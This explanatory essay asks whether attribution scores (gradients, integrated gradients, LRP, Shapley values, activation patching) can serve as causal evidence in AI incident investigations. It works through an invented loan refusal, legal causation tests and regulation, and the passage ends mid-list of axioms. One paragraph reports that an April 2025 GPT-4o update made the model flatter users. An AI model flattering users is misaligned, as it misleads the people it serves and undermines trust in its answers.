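# Whether Counterfactual-Free Explanations Can Serve as Evidence in AI Incident Investigations

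## What an investigation of an AI incident has to establish

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. This definition follows the OECD's, and most public incident databases use the same one or something close to it. After an incident, investigators have to work out what caused it, and much of that work is explaining why the model produced a particular output. Attribution methods give each input to the model, or each of its internal components, a score for its share in that output. Researchers disagree about whether such a score is evidence of a cause. The disagreement matters most when a regulator or a judge, who did not build the model, has to rely on the score.

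### A refused loan

In an invented case, a self-employed courier asks a bank for a loan to buy a van. The bank uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of default and refuses anyone whose estimate is above 10%. The model returns 14% for her, compared with 6% for an average applicant, so the bank refuses the loan. She borrows from another lender at a higher rate and then complains.

The applicant asks whether she would have got the loan if she lived somewhere else. A regulator asks whether the bank is turning down whole neighbourhoods. The bank's engineers ask what they should fix, if anything. One of them runs an attribution method, using the average applicant as the baseline, or reference point. The method divides up the eight-point difference between the applicant's estimate and the baseline. Her postcode gets +5, her short rental history +2, her existing debts +2 and her income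 −1.

Suppose the engineer replaces her postcode with an average one, leaves the rest of the application unchanged and runs the model again. It returns 11%, which is still above the cut-off, so the bank would have refused her anyway. Subtracting the postcode's five points from 14 gives 9, which is under the cut-off and would wrongly suggest that the postcode caused the refusal.

In this model, a postcode like hers adds seven points for someone with an ordinary rental history, but only three for someone whose rental history is as short as hers. The five in the attribution is a blend of the two, not an arithmetic mistake.

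Lenders can discriminate through proxies, which are seemingly neutral inputs that stand in for something a lender may not use, such as race. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains when companies must report serious incidents, gives the example of a lending model that uses postcodes and ends up rejecting applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

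Whether refusing the courier a van loan counts as an "incident" depends on the definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the current ones. California's law on frontier models covers "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and New York has adopted the same definition. A refused van loan does not meet that definition. The EU's AI Act includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but the Commission's draft would make these reportable only when they interfere with rights significantly and on a large scale. Under that draft, her refusal alone would not qualify as a rights breach, but a pattern of refusals across her district might.

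### The links in the chain

The question "Why did the bank refuse her?" combines three questions, and each needs its own evidence. The first is how the model's design or training data led to its behaviour, in this case how it treats postcodes. Perhaps the bank had few past borrowers in her district and most of them defaulted in one bad year. The second is what in her application led that model to output 14%. The third is how that output harmed her, by leading to a refusal and then a more expensive loan.

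*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from methods that aviation uses for human error and treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. Some of those causes are choices made in development, some are conditions at the time of use (such as a malicious web page or a tool that stopped responding), and some are errors in how the system handled its task. The causes in development can be hard to identify, even for the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused its GPT-4o model to flatter users. According to the paper, the company could offer only the hypothesis that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have together caused the behavior. An attribution for one flattering reply might have picked out words in the user's message, but it would not have shown whether those training changes were responsible.

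At the other end of the chain, the European Commission's draft proposes a test for whether a malfunction caused a harm. The malfunction counts as a cause if the harm, in the form it actually took, would not have happened without it or, in a softer version, probably would not have. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The draft allows the causal link to be indirect. In one of its examples, a scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable, and a lender then denies the loan. In the courier's case, an investigator would have to find out whether a correct score would have got her the van loan or whether the bank would have refused her anyway for some reason outside the model, and an explanation that assigns a score to her postcode can't establish that.

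Attribution bears mainly on the link from input to output. Scores for internal components also bear on this link, since they describe steps between the application and the 14%. Attribution can help a little with the design link, because an engineer who sees a large score for postcode knows which part of the training data to check first. Sometimes the law needs only the link from input to output. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who resubmits a loan application with only the applicant's race changed. It argues that if the decision changes and the use of race was improper, that is a legally sufficient explanation, and whether the cause was bad data or a bad algorithm is a matter for the company. The evidence in this example is counterfactual, however, because it comes from changing an input and observing the result.

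### What the answer is for

How much proof anyone needs depends on what they have to decide.

An internal review decides what to change. Sidhu and colleagues describe the main goal of incident analysis as preventing the next incident, so a good guess is often worth acting on. If the engineers drop postcode from the model and it makes little difference, they have lost some time. The bank has less room for error in what it tells the applicant. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, says in its official commentary that a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The regulation, as quoted in the CFPB's since-archived *Circular 2023-03* (2023), requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the engineers copy their attribution into the refusal letter, the bank is presenting a guess to the customer as the reason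 for the refusal.

A regulatory inquiry decides whether the lender broke a rule and what it must do about it. The inquiry needs stronger causal proof as it proceeds. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's reporting template first asks for the "likely cause" and leaves root causes to the final report, whereas the OECD's framework asks from the start whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. The Commission's draft also repeats the AI Act's restriction that, before telling the authorities, a company may not investigate in ways that alter the system and could spoil a later evaluation of the causes. This would presumably rule out retraining the courier's model, but not running a saved copy on an edited application. None of this binds European lenders yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has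 postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including credit assessment, and Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives the new starting date as 2 December 2027.

Under a rule it issued in April, the CFPB (2026) no longer treats a neutral practice as a violation of US federal credit law merely because it harms one group more than others. Lenders are still liable if they use neutral criteria as proxies with discriminatory intent, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. So a federal examiner who asks about the courier's postcode now needs to know why the bank put postcodes into the model. That question concerns the design link, and the answer is more likely to be in the bank's emails than in any score.

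In litigation, a court decides whether the bank is liable for this applicant's loss. It applies the but-for test, along with other legal tests of causation, to that one past event. Figures about applicants in general do not settle the question. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that statistics can reveal bias in a loan system, and that some discrimination shows up only in aggregate, but they add that such evidence cannot establish blame for a particular decision.

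### Patterns, average effects and single cases

The standard way to describe the gap between applicants in general and this applicant is the ladder of causation, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The bank's records can illustrate all three.

Suppose the bank refused 40% of applicants from the courier's district last year and 20% of applicants elsewhere. This association could also arise if the model ignored postcodes and people in the district had lower incomes.

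Next, the engineers take last year's thousand applications from the district, replace every postcode with an average one and rerun the model. Refusals fall from 400 to 300. This test is an intervention, which means deliberately changing one input, instruction or component, running the system again and comparing the outputs. It shows that the postcode affects refusals on average, which is important for a regulator worried about the district to know.

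The courier's question is counterfactual. She is asking whether a different postcode would have got her the loan if everything else in her application had stayed the same. The rerun of her application gave 11%, so a different postcode would not have got her the loan, although it would have for a hundred of her neighbours. A change of postcode might also leave the total number of refusals unchanged, because it helps as many applicants as it hurts, and still decide the outcome for one of them.

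Each step up the ladder requires stronger assumptions or better data. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) uses the example of a drug. Giving the drug to people can show whether it improves health. It is harder to establish what would have happened to one patient who took the drug if that patient had not taken it, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A bank that has kept both the model and the application is in a better position, since it can rerun the same case as often as it likes.

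That advantage depends on being able to change one factor without changing the rest of the input, as with a postcode on a form. Doshi-Velez and colleagues ask how anyone would show that a security system does not discriminate by gender when its input is a photograph of a face. The tester would need a second face that was the same in every way except gender, and it is not obvious what that would look like.

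The same difficulty arises inside a language model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a chatbot that declines harmful requests. If a pattern of internal activity predicts when the model declines, researchers may conclude that the information is present at that point, but not that the pattern makes the model decline. If they replace the activity and the model declines more often, they have shown an effect on the prompts they tried. They have not shown what would have made the model decline the one request on which somebody tricked it. The paper considers claims of that sort largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, partly because edits to a model's internals don't come with reliable labels for the concepts they change. Its general rule is that evidence for one kind of claim does not justify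 the next, stronger kind, and it finds that researchers often describe correlations as causes.

### Where attribution fits

The courier's list of scores does not clearly fit any of these levels. It is more than a correlation across past applicants, because the method used the bank's model and her application. It also concerns her individual case, which is what a court cares about. But the list includes the five and not the eleven, so it omits what the model returns for her application when the postcode changes, which is the fact that settled her question.

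A counterfactual-free explanation accounts for an output without reporting what the system does when someone changes the suspected cause. Some attribution methods run the model on altered inputs, but they report only the share of the output attributed to each part of the input, so the reader still has to infer the result of the change.

How much the gap matters depends on what people want from an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues list questions that an explanation may have to answer in law, including what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. A ranked list of scores looks like a direct answer to the first question, while the but-for test addresses the second. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, took a position between the two in a 2025 judgment,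 summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data went into the assessment and how they were used, and added that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have led to a different result.

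The dispute is over whether a score computed without testing the suspected cause can support a finding that it was the actual cause. One view is that it can, because the score comes from the same calculation that produced the output, and a faithful account of that calculation is already causal evidence. Another is that only an intervention can show a cause, so an untested score proves nothing about what would have happened otherwise. A more practical view is that investigators should use the scores to choose what to test and base the finding on the test results.

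## How attribution scores are computed and what they leave out

Whether an attribution score can stand in for a test depends partly on how it is computed. Every attribution method starts with a model f, which turns inputs x₁ to xₙ into an output f(x), and gives each input a score. Most methods also need a baseline x′, and with most of these the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), as the courier's scores did. The methods differ in how they compute the scores and in how often they run the model on anything other than the original input.

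### Slopes at a single point

The plain gradient is the slope of the output at the actual input:

scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

The slope for an input measures only how fast the output would change if that input rose by a tiny amount. Engineers can compute the slopes for all of a neural network's inputs in one backward pass, a calculation from the output back to the inputs that is also used in training. The amount of computation hardly depends on the number of inputs, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

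A slope is not yet a share of anything. If the bank records debts in cents instead of euros, the slope for debts becomes a hundred times smaller, although the model's behaviour is the same. Gradient times input removes the problem by multiplying the two:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, this is exactly the term that each input adds to the sum.

Gradient times input also estimates how much the output would fall if an input were removed. Close to x, a smooth function is approximately linear, so changing an input by δᵢ changes the output by roughly δᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is called a first-order approximation. Removing an input means moving it from its actual value to its baseline value, so the predicted fall in the output is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. With a baseline of zero, this is gradient times input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important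 Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that anyone who uses gradient times input has therefore chosen an all-zero baseline, whether they meant to or not.

Engineers use the same forecast for components inside a language model. The real experiment is activation patching. They run the model on two matched prompts, which might differ in one name, copy a component's activity from one run into the other, and record the change in the output. If a is the component's activity, δ the change to it and M the output they are measuring, the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with the estimate ∇M · δ, the slope times the change, which a single backward pass provides for every component at once. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write out the error:

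true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H holds the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. If the output responds linearly, both error terms are zero and the forecast is exact. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to nonlinearity in the layers after the component, not to the component itself. They correct for it by computing the H term with one more backward pass.

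The gradient badly mispredicts the effect of removing an input where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-input example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns x no importance and predicts that removing it would change nothing, but setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

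Something similar could easily happen in lending. Suppose a model adds risk for each missed payment up to the third. For an applicant with ten missed payments, the slope is zero because nine would have given the same score, even though the first three raised it.

Language models also contain functions that level off. One is softmax, which the attention step uses to turn a score for each earlier word into a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the word counts. Softmax is almost flat near both ends of that range. *AtP* (2024) reports that the straight-line estimate is particularly poor in these flat regions, and proposes recomputing the softmax exactly and approximating only what comes after it.

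Slopes can also overstate an effect. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the slope is 2, so the predicted drop in output from setting x to 0 is 2, but the actual drop is only 1. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) plots a case inside a language model in which the response curves this way and the slope overstates the effect of the full replacement. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still cites the adequacy of the approximation as an open problem.

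### Slopes averaged along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids relying on the slope at one point. It averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

At α = 0 the model receives the baseline, at α = 1 the real input, and at α = 0.3 a blend 30% of the way from the baseline to the real input. In practice, an engineer computes the slope at 20 to 300 blends and averages the results.

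In the example that levels off, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise. Adding up the slopes along any path gives the total change, so the scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the actual input and its output at the baseline, but it does not determine how much of that difference each input gets. For example, suppose f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and actual input (1, 3). Because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, integrated gradients gives x₁ the full score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Yet setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, so an input can score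 zero even though the outcome would not have happened without it.

### Shares passed back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for image classifiers. Suppose neuron k has been handed relevance Rₖ. Each neuron i that feeds it supplied aᵢwᵢₖ, its activity times the weight of the connection, and gets back a proportional part:

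Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

If a neuron has a relevance of 0.9 and the three neurons feeding it contributed 4, 3 and −1, they receive relevance of 0.6, 0.45 and −0.15, which still adds up to 0.9. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the relevance it receives from them and passes the sum back in the same way.

This calculation uses only the original run. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that many ways of distributing the relevance keep the total constant, and that some give meaningless results. Shrikumar and colleagues add that the original LRP formulas, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, equal gradient times input up to a scaling factor, so they also give an input a score of zero where the slope is zero. Their own method, DeepLIFT, can give such an input a non-zero score because it distributes the difference between the actual run and a run on a reference input.

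Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that are wired differently but return the same output for every possible input. Both LRP and DeepLIFT score the inputs differently in one network than in the other. The difference in scores therefore reflects how the networks compute the output, not how the inputs affect it. That might be useful to someone who wants to trace the calculation, but it doesn't help with the but-for test.

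### Shares averaged over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Sheh (2026) illustrates them with a three-person kayak in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk for US insurance regulators. Alice, Bob and Carol together paddle 9 km in an hour. Alone, they paddle 5, 4 and 6 km respectively. In pairs, Alice and Bob paddle 7 km, Alice and Carol 8 km, and Bob and Carol 7 km.

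To work out Alice's share, imagine the three getting into the boat one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much she adds when she gets in. She adds 5 km to an empty boat, 3 if Bob is already there, 2 if Carol is and 2 if both are. In general:

φᵢ = Σ over S of (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S with i) − v(S))

S is a group that does not include i, s is its size, and v is what a group achieves. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S get in before i. For Alice, the weights are ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓, and her share is 3⅙ km. Bob's share is 2⅙ km and Carol's is 3⅔ km, so the three shares add up to 9 km.

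If Alice stays ashore, though, the boat goes 7 km instead of 9. Her absence shortens the trip by 2 km, which is less than her Shapley value of 3⅙ km. Without Bob the trip is 1 km shorter, and without Carol it is 2 km shorter, so the three losses add up to 5 km, not 9. Both sets of figures are correct. A Shapley value averages a person's contribution over teams of all sizes, whereas the but-for test measures the effect of removing one person from the full team.

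The same thing happened to the courier. Suppose the bank's engineer used Shapley values, and the courier's debts and income simply add their points. Her postcode's score of five is then the average of its two effects, seven points if it is added before her rental history and three if it is added after. Her rental history scores two, so for the totals to work out, it must add four points at an ordinary postcode and none at hers. Replacing her rental history with an average one would therefore leave her estimate at 14%, despite its score of +2.

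Most models can't run with an input such as postcode left blank, so something has to fill the gap. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used version called SHAP, uses an average. It defines v(S) as the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. To make the calculation manageable, SHAP often treats the inputs as independent of one another. In effect, the software tries many values for the missing input and averages the results. Sheh gives the example of a model that uses age and height. To score the age of a one-year-old, SHAP will run the model on one-year-olds who are six feet tall. Since the model was trained on no such cases, its output may be close to random.

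An engineer can avoid such inputs by filling gaps only with values that fit the rest of the record, but this can give credit to inputs the model never uses. For example, if a model reads a postcode and ignores a district code that always matches it, each gets half the credit, because knowing either one is enough to predict the output. A regulator looking for proxies might find this informative, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know what the model used. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that the two ways of filling gaps agree only if the inputs are independent, which the entries on a loan application seldom are.

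Shapley values and integrated gradients can also disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Shapley values split the credit equally, while integrated gradients gives it all to x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". This matters if an expert witness describes a method as the only correct one. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution scores that satisfy three conditions, but the proof doesn't settle what values to substitute for missing inputs. For integrated gradients, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers replacements with different conditions.

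### Splitting a language model's output by component

Language models allow a more direct kind of decomposition. In a transformer, the design behind most of them, each component adds its result to a running total. At the end the model rescales the total and multiplies it by a fixed vector for each possible next word, which gives that word's score, or logit. Since the total is a sum, the logit is one too:

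logit of a word = Σⱼ (cⱼ · u) / s

Here cⱼ is what component j added to the total, u is the vector for the word, and s is the rescaling factor from the original run. Each term is one component's score. Zhang and Wang describe this final path as mostly linear, which is why the split works. But s also depends on the total, so removing a component would change s slightly, while the method holds it fixed.

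The larger omission is that the scores ignore how later components respond to earlier ones, since components also read the running total. Suppose an AI agent deletes a file, and component A added 2 to the logit for "delete" while a later component B added 1. If B adds its 1 only when A is active, removing A takes away all 3 points. But B might instead be a backup that adds 3 points when A is inactive, in which case removing A changes nothing. The direct scores are 2 and 1 in both cases, because they measure what each component added in the original run and leave out what later components would have added if that run had gone differently.

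### How much testing each method involves

"Counterfactual-free" is therefore a matter of degree.

| Method | What the engineer runs | What the score reports | Result of one named change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | Original input, one backward pass | Slope at that input, alone or times the input | No |
| LRP | Original input, one backward pass | Share of the output passed back through the layers | No |
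| Direct decomposition | Original input | What each component added to the output | No |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 blends of input and baseline | Average slope, times distance from baseline | No |
| Exact Shapley values | All 2ⁿ mixtures of actual and baseline values | Average contribution over all orders | Computed, then averaged with others |
| Occlusion, activation patching | One altered run per input or component | Change in the output | Yes |

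To compute integrated gradients, the engineer runs the model on hundreds of blends of an average applicant and the courier. Each blend changes all the inputs together, so one might be 30% of the way from the average applicant to the courier in postcode, rental history, debts and income alike. The courier asked what would happen if only her postcode were average, and none of the blends tests that case.

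Her application has four inputs, so calculating exact Shapley values against one average applicant takes sixteen runs. One of them is her application with only the postcode replaced. The engineer's software computed the 11% in that run, averaged it with the other results and reported a score of five. Saving the 11% would have answered her question without any extra runs.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) divides a credit record into six groups of inputs. For each comparison applicant, it needs 64 runs to cover every mixture of the two records, including those that replace only one group. The number of runs doubles with each added input or group and passes a million at twenty, so engineers working with larger models test only a sample of the mixtures and may miss the one that matters.

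Occlusion, in the last row, replaces one part of the input and measures how much the output changes. People usually list it among attribution methods, but it is also an intervention, so the objection to untested scores does not apply to it. For the other methods, Sarpong and Commey warn against reading a score as how much the output would change if the input changed by one unit. No standard attribution method supports that reading without strong extra assumptions.

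### Two models with the same scores

Two very small models show what an average can hide. Each has two inputs, with an actual input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). The first, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), is Shrikumar and colleagues' example of levelling off. The second, f = x₁ × x₂, is Sarpong and Commey's example of interaction. Both models return 1 for the actual input and 0 for the baseline.

For integrated gradients, both inputs equal α along the straight line. In the first model, the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2α, so the slope for each input is 1 until α reaches ½ and zero after that, which averages to ½. In the second model, the slope for x₁ is x₂, which equals α, and the average of α between 0 and 1 is also ½. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added, and this also gives ½ in both models. In the first model, whichever input comes first adds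 1 and the other adds nothing, while in the second model the first adds nothing and the other adds 1.

| | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁ × x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Output with one input removed | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both removed | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, either input is enough without the other, so removing one does not change the output and neither passes the but-for test. In the second model, the output requires both inputs, so both pass. A fact-finder who has only the scores, 0.5 and 0.5, cannot tell which model produced them, and more precision would not help because the scores are already exact.

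Gradient times input, the method that needs the least compute, does better here, but only by luck. Its scores differ between the two models and match the effect of removing one input. For the first model, it gives scores of 0 and 0 at (1, 1), where removing one input leaves the output unchanged. It gives the same scores at (2, 0), even though removing x₁ there changes the output from 1 to 0.

Sudjianto and Burakov compare two pairs of entries in credit records. In the first pair, both entries record the same late payment, so if one is deleted, the other still carries the information. In the second, the entries predict default only in combination, so deleting one removes the predictive value of both. Shapley values split the evidence equally within each pair. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they had not addressed interactions between inputs.

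### From a score to a refusal

There are obstacles besides interactions. Suppose a model only adds up its inputs and gives an applicant a risk score of 0.9, made up of 0.5 for missed payments, 0.3 for debts and 0.1 for a short credit history. The lender refuses anyone above 0.3. Every method that measures contributions from zero produces these three numbers, and each number is exactly how far the score would fall without that input.

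Without the missed payments, the largest contributor, the score is 0.4 and the lender still refuses. Without the debts it is 0.6, and without the short history 0.8, so removing any single input would not have changed the decision. The lender would have approved only if the missed payments and at least one of the other two inputs were removed. Removing the missed payments and the short history leaves exactly 0.3, which is not above the limit. Even in a model this simple, the largest contributor need not be an input whose removal would have led to approval.

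Anyone who knows the limit can work out the answer here by subtraction, but only because the model is additive. Subtraction gave the wrong answer for the courier. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), written at the bank Wells Fargo, likewise calls explaining refusals straightforward for additive models and non-trivial once there are interactions.

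An engineer could try to attribute the refusal itself instead of the risk score, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Gradients are useless for this because the output is constant on either side of the limit. Shapley values do work, and give the missed payments ⅔ and the debts and short history ⅙ each, since each of the smaller two triggers the refusal in one of the six orders in which the factors can be added. Although all three factors get a share, removing just one of them would not have reversed the refusal. The debts now have the same weight as the short history, but they had three times its weight when the risk score was attributed. An investigator who compares two attributions should therefore first check that they explain the same output.

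### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline represents the cause's absence. They suggest a black image for pictures and use a vector of zeros for text, though that vector does not correspond to any real text. Zero is not neutral on a loan application, because having no debt is excellent and having no income is terrible. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and to try several baselines if in doubt.

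The effect of the choice of baseline is easy to see in a linear model. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the inputs are independent, an input's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. Suppose each €1,000 of debt adds half a point of risk and the courier owes €9,000. With the same model and the same debts, her debts score +2 against an average applicant who owes €5,000, +3 against the average approved customer, who owes €3,000, and −1 against another self-employed driver who owes €11,000.

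When inputs interact, changing the baseline can move credit from one input to another. For x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives 0.5 and 0.5 from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from a baseline of (1, 0), because only the second input now differs from its baseline value. Two opposing experts could each correctly report one of these results in court.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often this changes the reason for a refusal. They simulated credit applicants, trained a model on them and explained 400 refusals in each of five rounds. They compared each refused applicant first with a random sample of people who had only just passed, then with the people in that same narrow band whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. Switching comparison groups changed the main reason for refusal in 32% of cases. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula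 behind the simulation changed it in only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered much more than the model's errors.

One applicant, chosen because the shift was especially large, has a recent, seriously overdue account and is using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The random group also uses 53%, but nearly half of them have no late payments, so late payments come out as the main reason and revolving credit counts for almost nothing. Everyone in the similar group has paid late at some point, but on average they use only 27% of their credit, so revolving credit becomes the main reason, with almost twice the weight of late payments. US credit rules do not settle which explanation is right, because the official interpretations of Regulation B, which governs refusal letters, accept comparisons both with applicants at or slightly above the passing score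 and with all applicants.

A rerun also needs a replacement value. The courier's 11% came from substituting an average postcode, and a postcode from the bank's safest district might have brought her under 10%. But anyone who reports a rerun has to say what they changed and what they changed it to, whereas a list of scores can easily reach a regulator or a judge with no mention of the baseline.

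## The case for accepting attribution as causal evidence

Those who would let a court rely on attribution scores can accept that the scores are incomplete, as most evidence is. They argue that an attribution describes the calculation that produced the output, and that a fact-finder can combine it with the other evidence to infer the cause without a separate test of each factor.

### Explainability methods in an accident investigation

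*Black is the new orange* (Padovan, Martins and Reed, 2022), published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, sets out a detailed proposal along these lines, based on English and Brazilian law. Accident investigators already gather facts, reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the contributing factors and look for what lay behind each of them. The article adds explainability methods to this process, mainly when investigators collect information about the factors, rather than asking courts to accept a new kind of investigation.

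The procedure depends on a recorder. Padovan and colleagues want AI systems to carry an equivalent of an aircraft's "black box", which would store inputs, outputs and internal states as data that no interested party could alter. They compare its log to a witness's statement, and the use of explainability methods to an interview with that witness.

In the paper's main example, a human driver swerves towards a self-driving car to see how it will react, planning to swerve back. The car changes lanes to avoid a collision and hits a third vehicle. Tyre marks and the cars' data show who moved where, but not why the self-driving car changed lanes or whether its software had detected the third vehicle.

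An expert following the proposal would start with an evaluation script, which lists the questions and pairs each with a test that could answer it. The recording alone may show whether the car detected the third vehicle. To find out why the software chose that lane, the expert needs a method that explains a single decision. The article favours Shapley values for this over LIME, which trains a simple model to imitate the original on similar cases. The expert then runs the tests and writes up the findings in lay terms for the accident report, which goes to the court.

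Padovan and colleagues conclude that such explanations are enough to determine liability. They say the explanations can establish both factual causation, which courts usually assess with the but-for test, and the unbroken chain from negligence to injury that the law also requires. Grozdanovski, in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, argues that causal explanations of AI-related harm need explainable AI. *Explanations for Lawyers* treats it as an open question whether current methods give courts what they need to judge a claim for compensation.

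However, besides computing scores, the expert in the car example simulates the accident from the recorded data, uses counterfactuals to explain the lane change, and alters copies of the data to test hypotheses. The article therefore doesn't show that Shapley values alone would satisfy the but-for test, and it reports no trial of the whole procedure on a real accident. The data may also be difficult to obtain. *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes*, by Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, works through a self-driving collision in the UK civil courts and discusses the problems of obtaining and presenting evidence about an AI system's decisions.

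### The model as a known function

A doctor has to infer much of the mechanism behind a patient's illness, but the bank's engineer has the whole mechanism, because the model is the function that turned the courier's application into 14%. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats the inputs of an algorithm as causes of its output for this reason.

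They separate an applicant's real characteristics from the values that somebody enters into the model. In the real world, postcode, income and rental history influence one another in ways that nobody fully knows. On the form, an engineer can change the postcode and leave everything else as it was. The average output after setting a group of inputs S to the applicant's values is therefore:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

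"Do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention, and R stands for the remaining inputs. The right-hand side is what SHAP usually computes when it fills in missing inputs with other applicants' values, whether or not those values fit the rest of the application. Lundberg and Lee presented it as an approximation that holds when inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the correct definition, rather than the quantity it was meant to approximate.

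On this account, a Shapley value is calculated entirely from the results of interventions. The courier's +5 is the average of her postcode's two effects, seven points and three, and both figures describe the model correctly. Gradients can be defended in a similar way, because a gradient gives the effect of a very small intervention, though the engineer derives that effect from the function instead of measuring it.

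But this argument shows only that inputs cause outputs, which nobody in the courier's case disputes. She wants to know whether her postcode made the difference between a refusal and a loan. She can learn that from the figure of three, but not from the average of three and seven. Anyone who has the function can also run it again with a different postcode, so the argument supports testing at least as much as it supports relying on the score.

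Janzing and colleagues also restrict their claim to "this technical input / output system". *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that in the real world, a change in one input may cause a change in another. If the courier had lived elsewhere, her rent would probably have been different, and perhaps her debts too. The paper therefore estimates an input's total effect and splits it into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other inputs. This requires some knowledge of how the inputs affect one another. *cc-Shapley* (2026) likewise says that measuring the importance of inputs requires causal context.

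The objection applies equally to the engineer's rerun, which also changed one field and held the others fixed. The narrow question seems the right one for a dispute about what the model did with her form. A court deciding how living in that district disadvantaged her may need the wider effect, which neither the score nor the rerun provides.

### Axioms for dividing credit

There are endless ways to divide eight points among four inputs, and an opposing expert will ask why the bank's engineer chose this one. Supporters of integrated gradients and Shapley values can answer with axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable division should meet. Janzing and colleagues list five:

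- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.
- **Sensitivity:** an input that the model ignores scores zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two models that return the same output for every possible input get the same scores.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
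- **Symmetry:** two inputs that the model treats interchangeably get equal scores if their values and baselines are equal.

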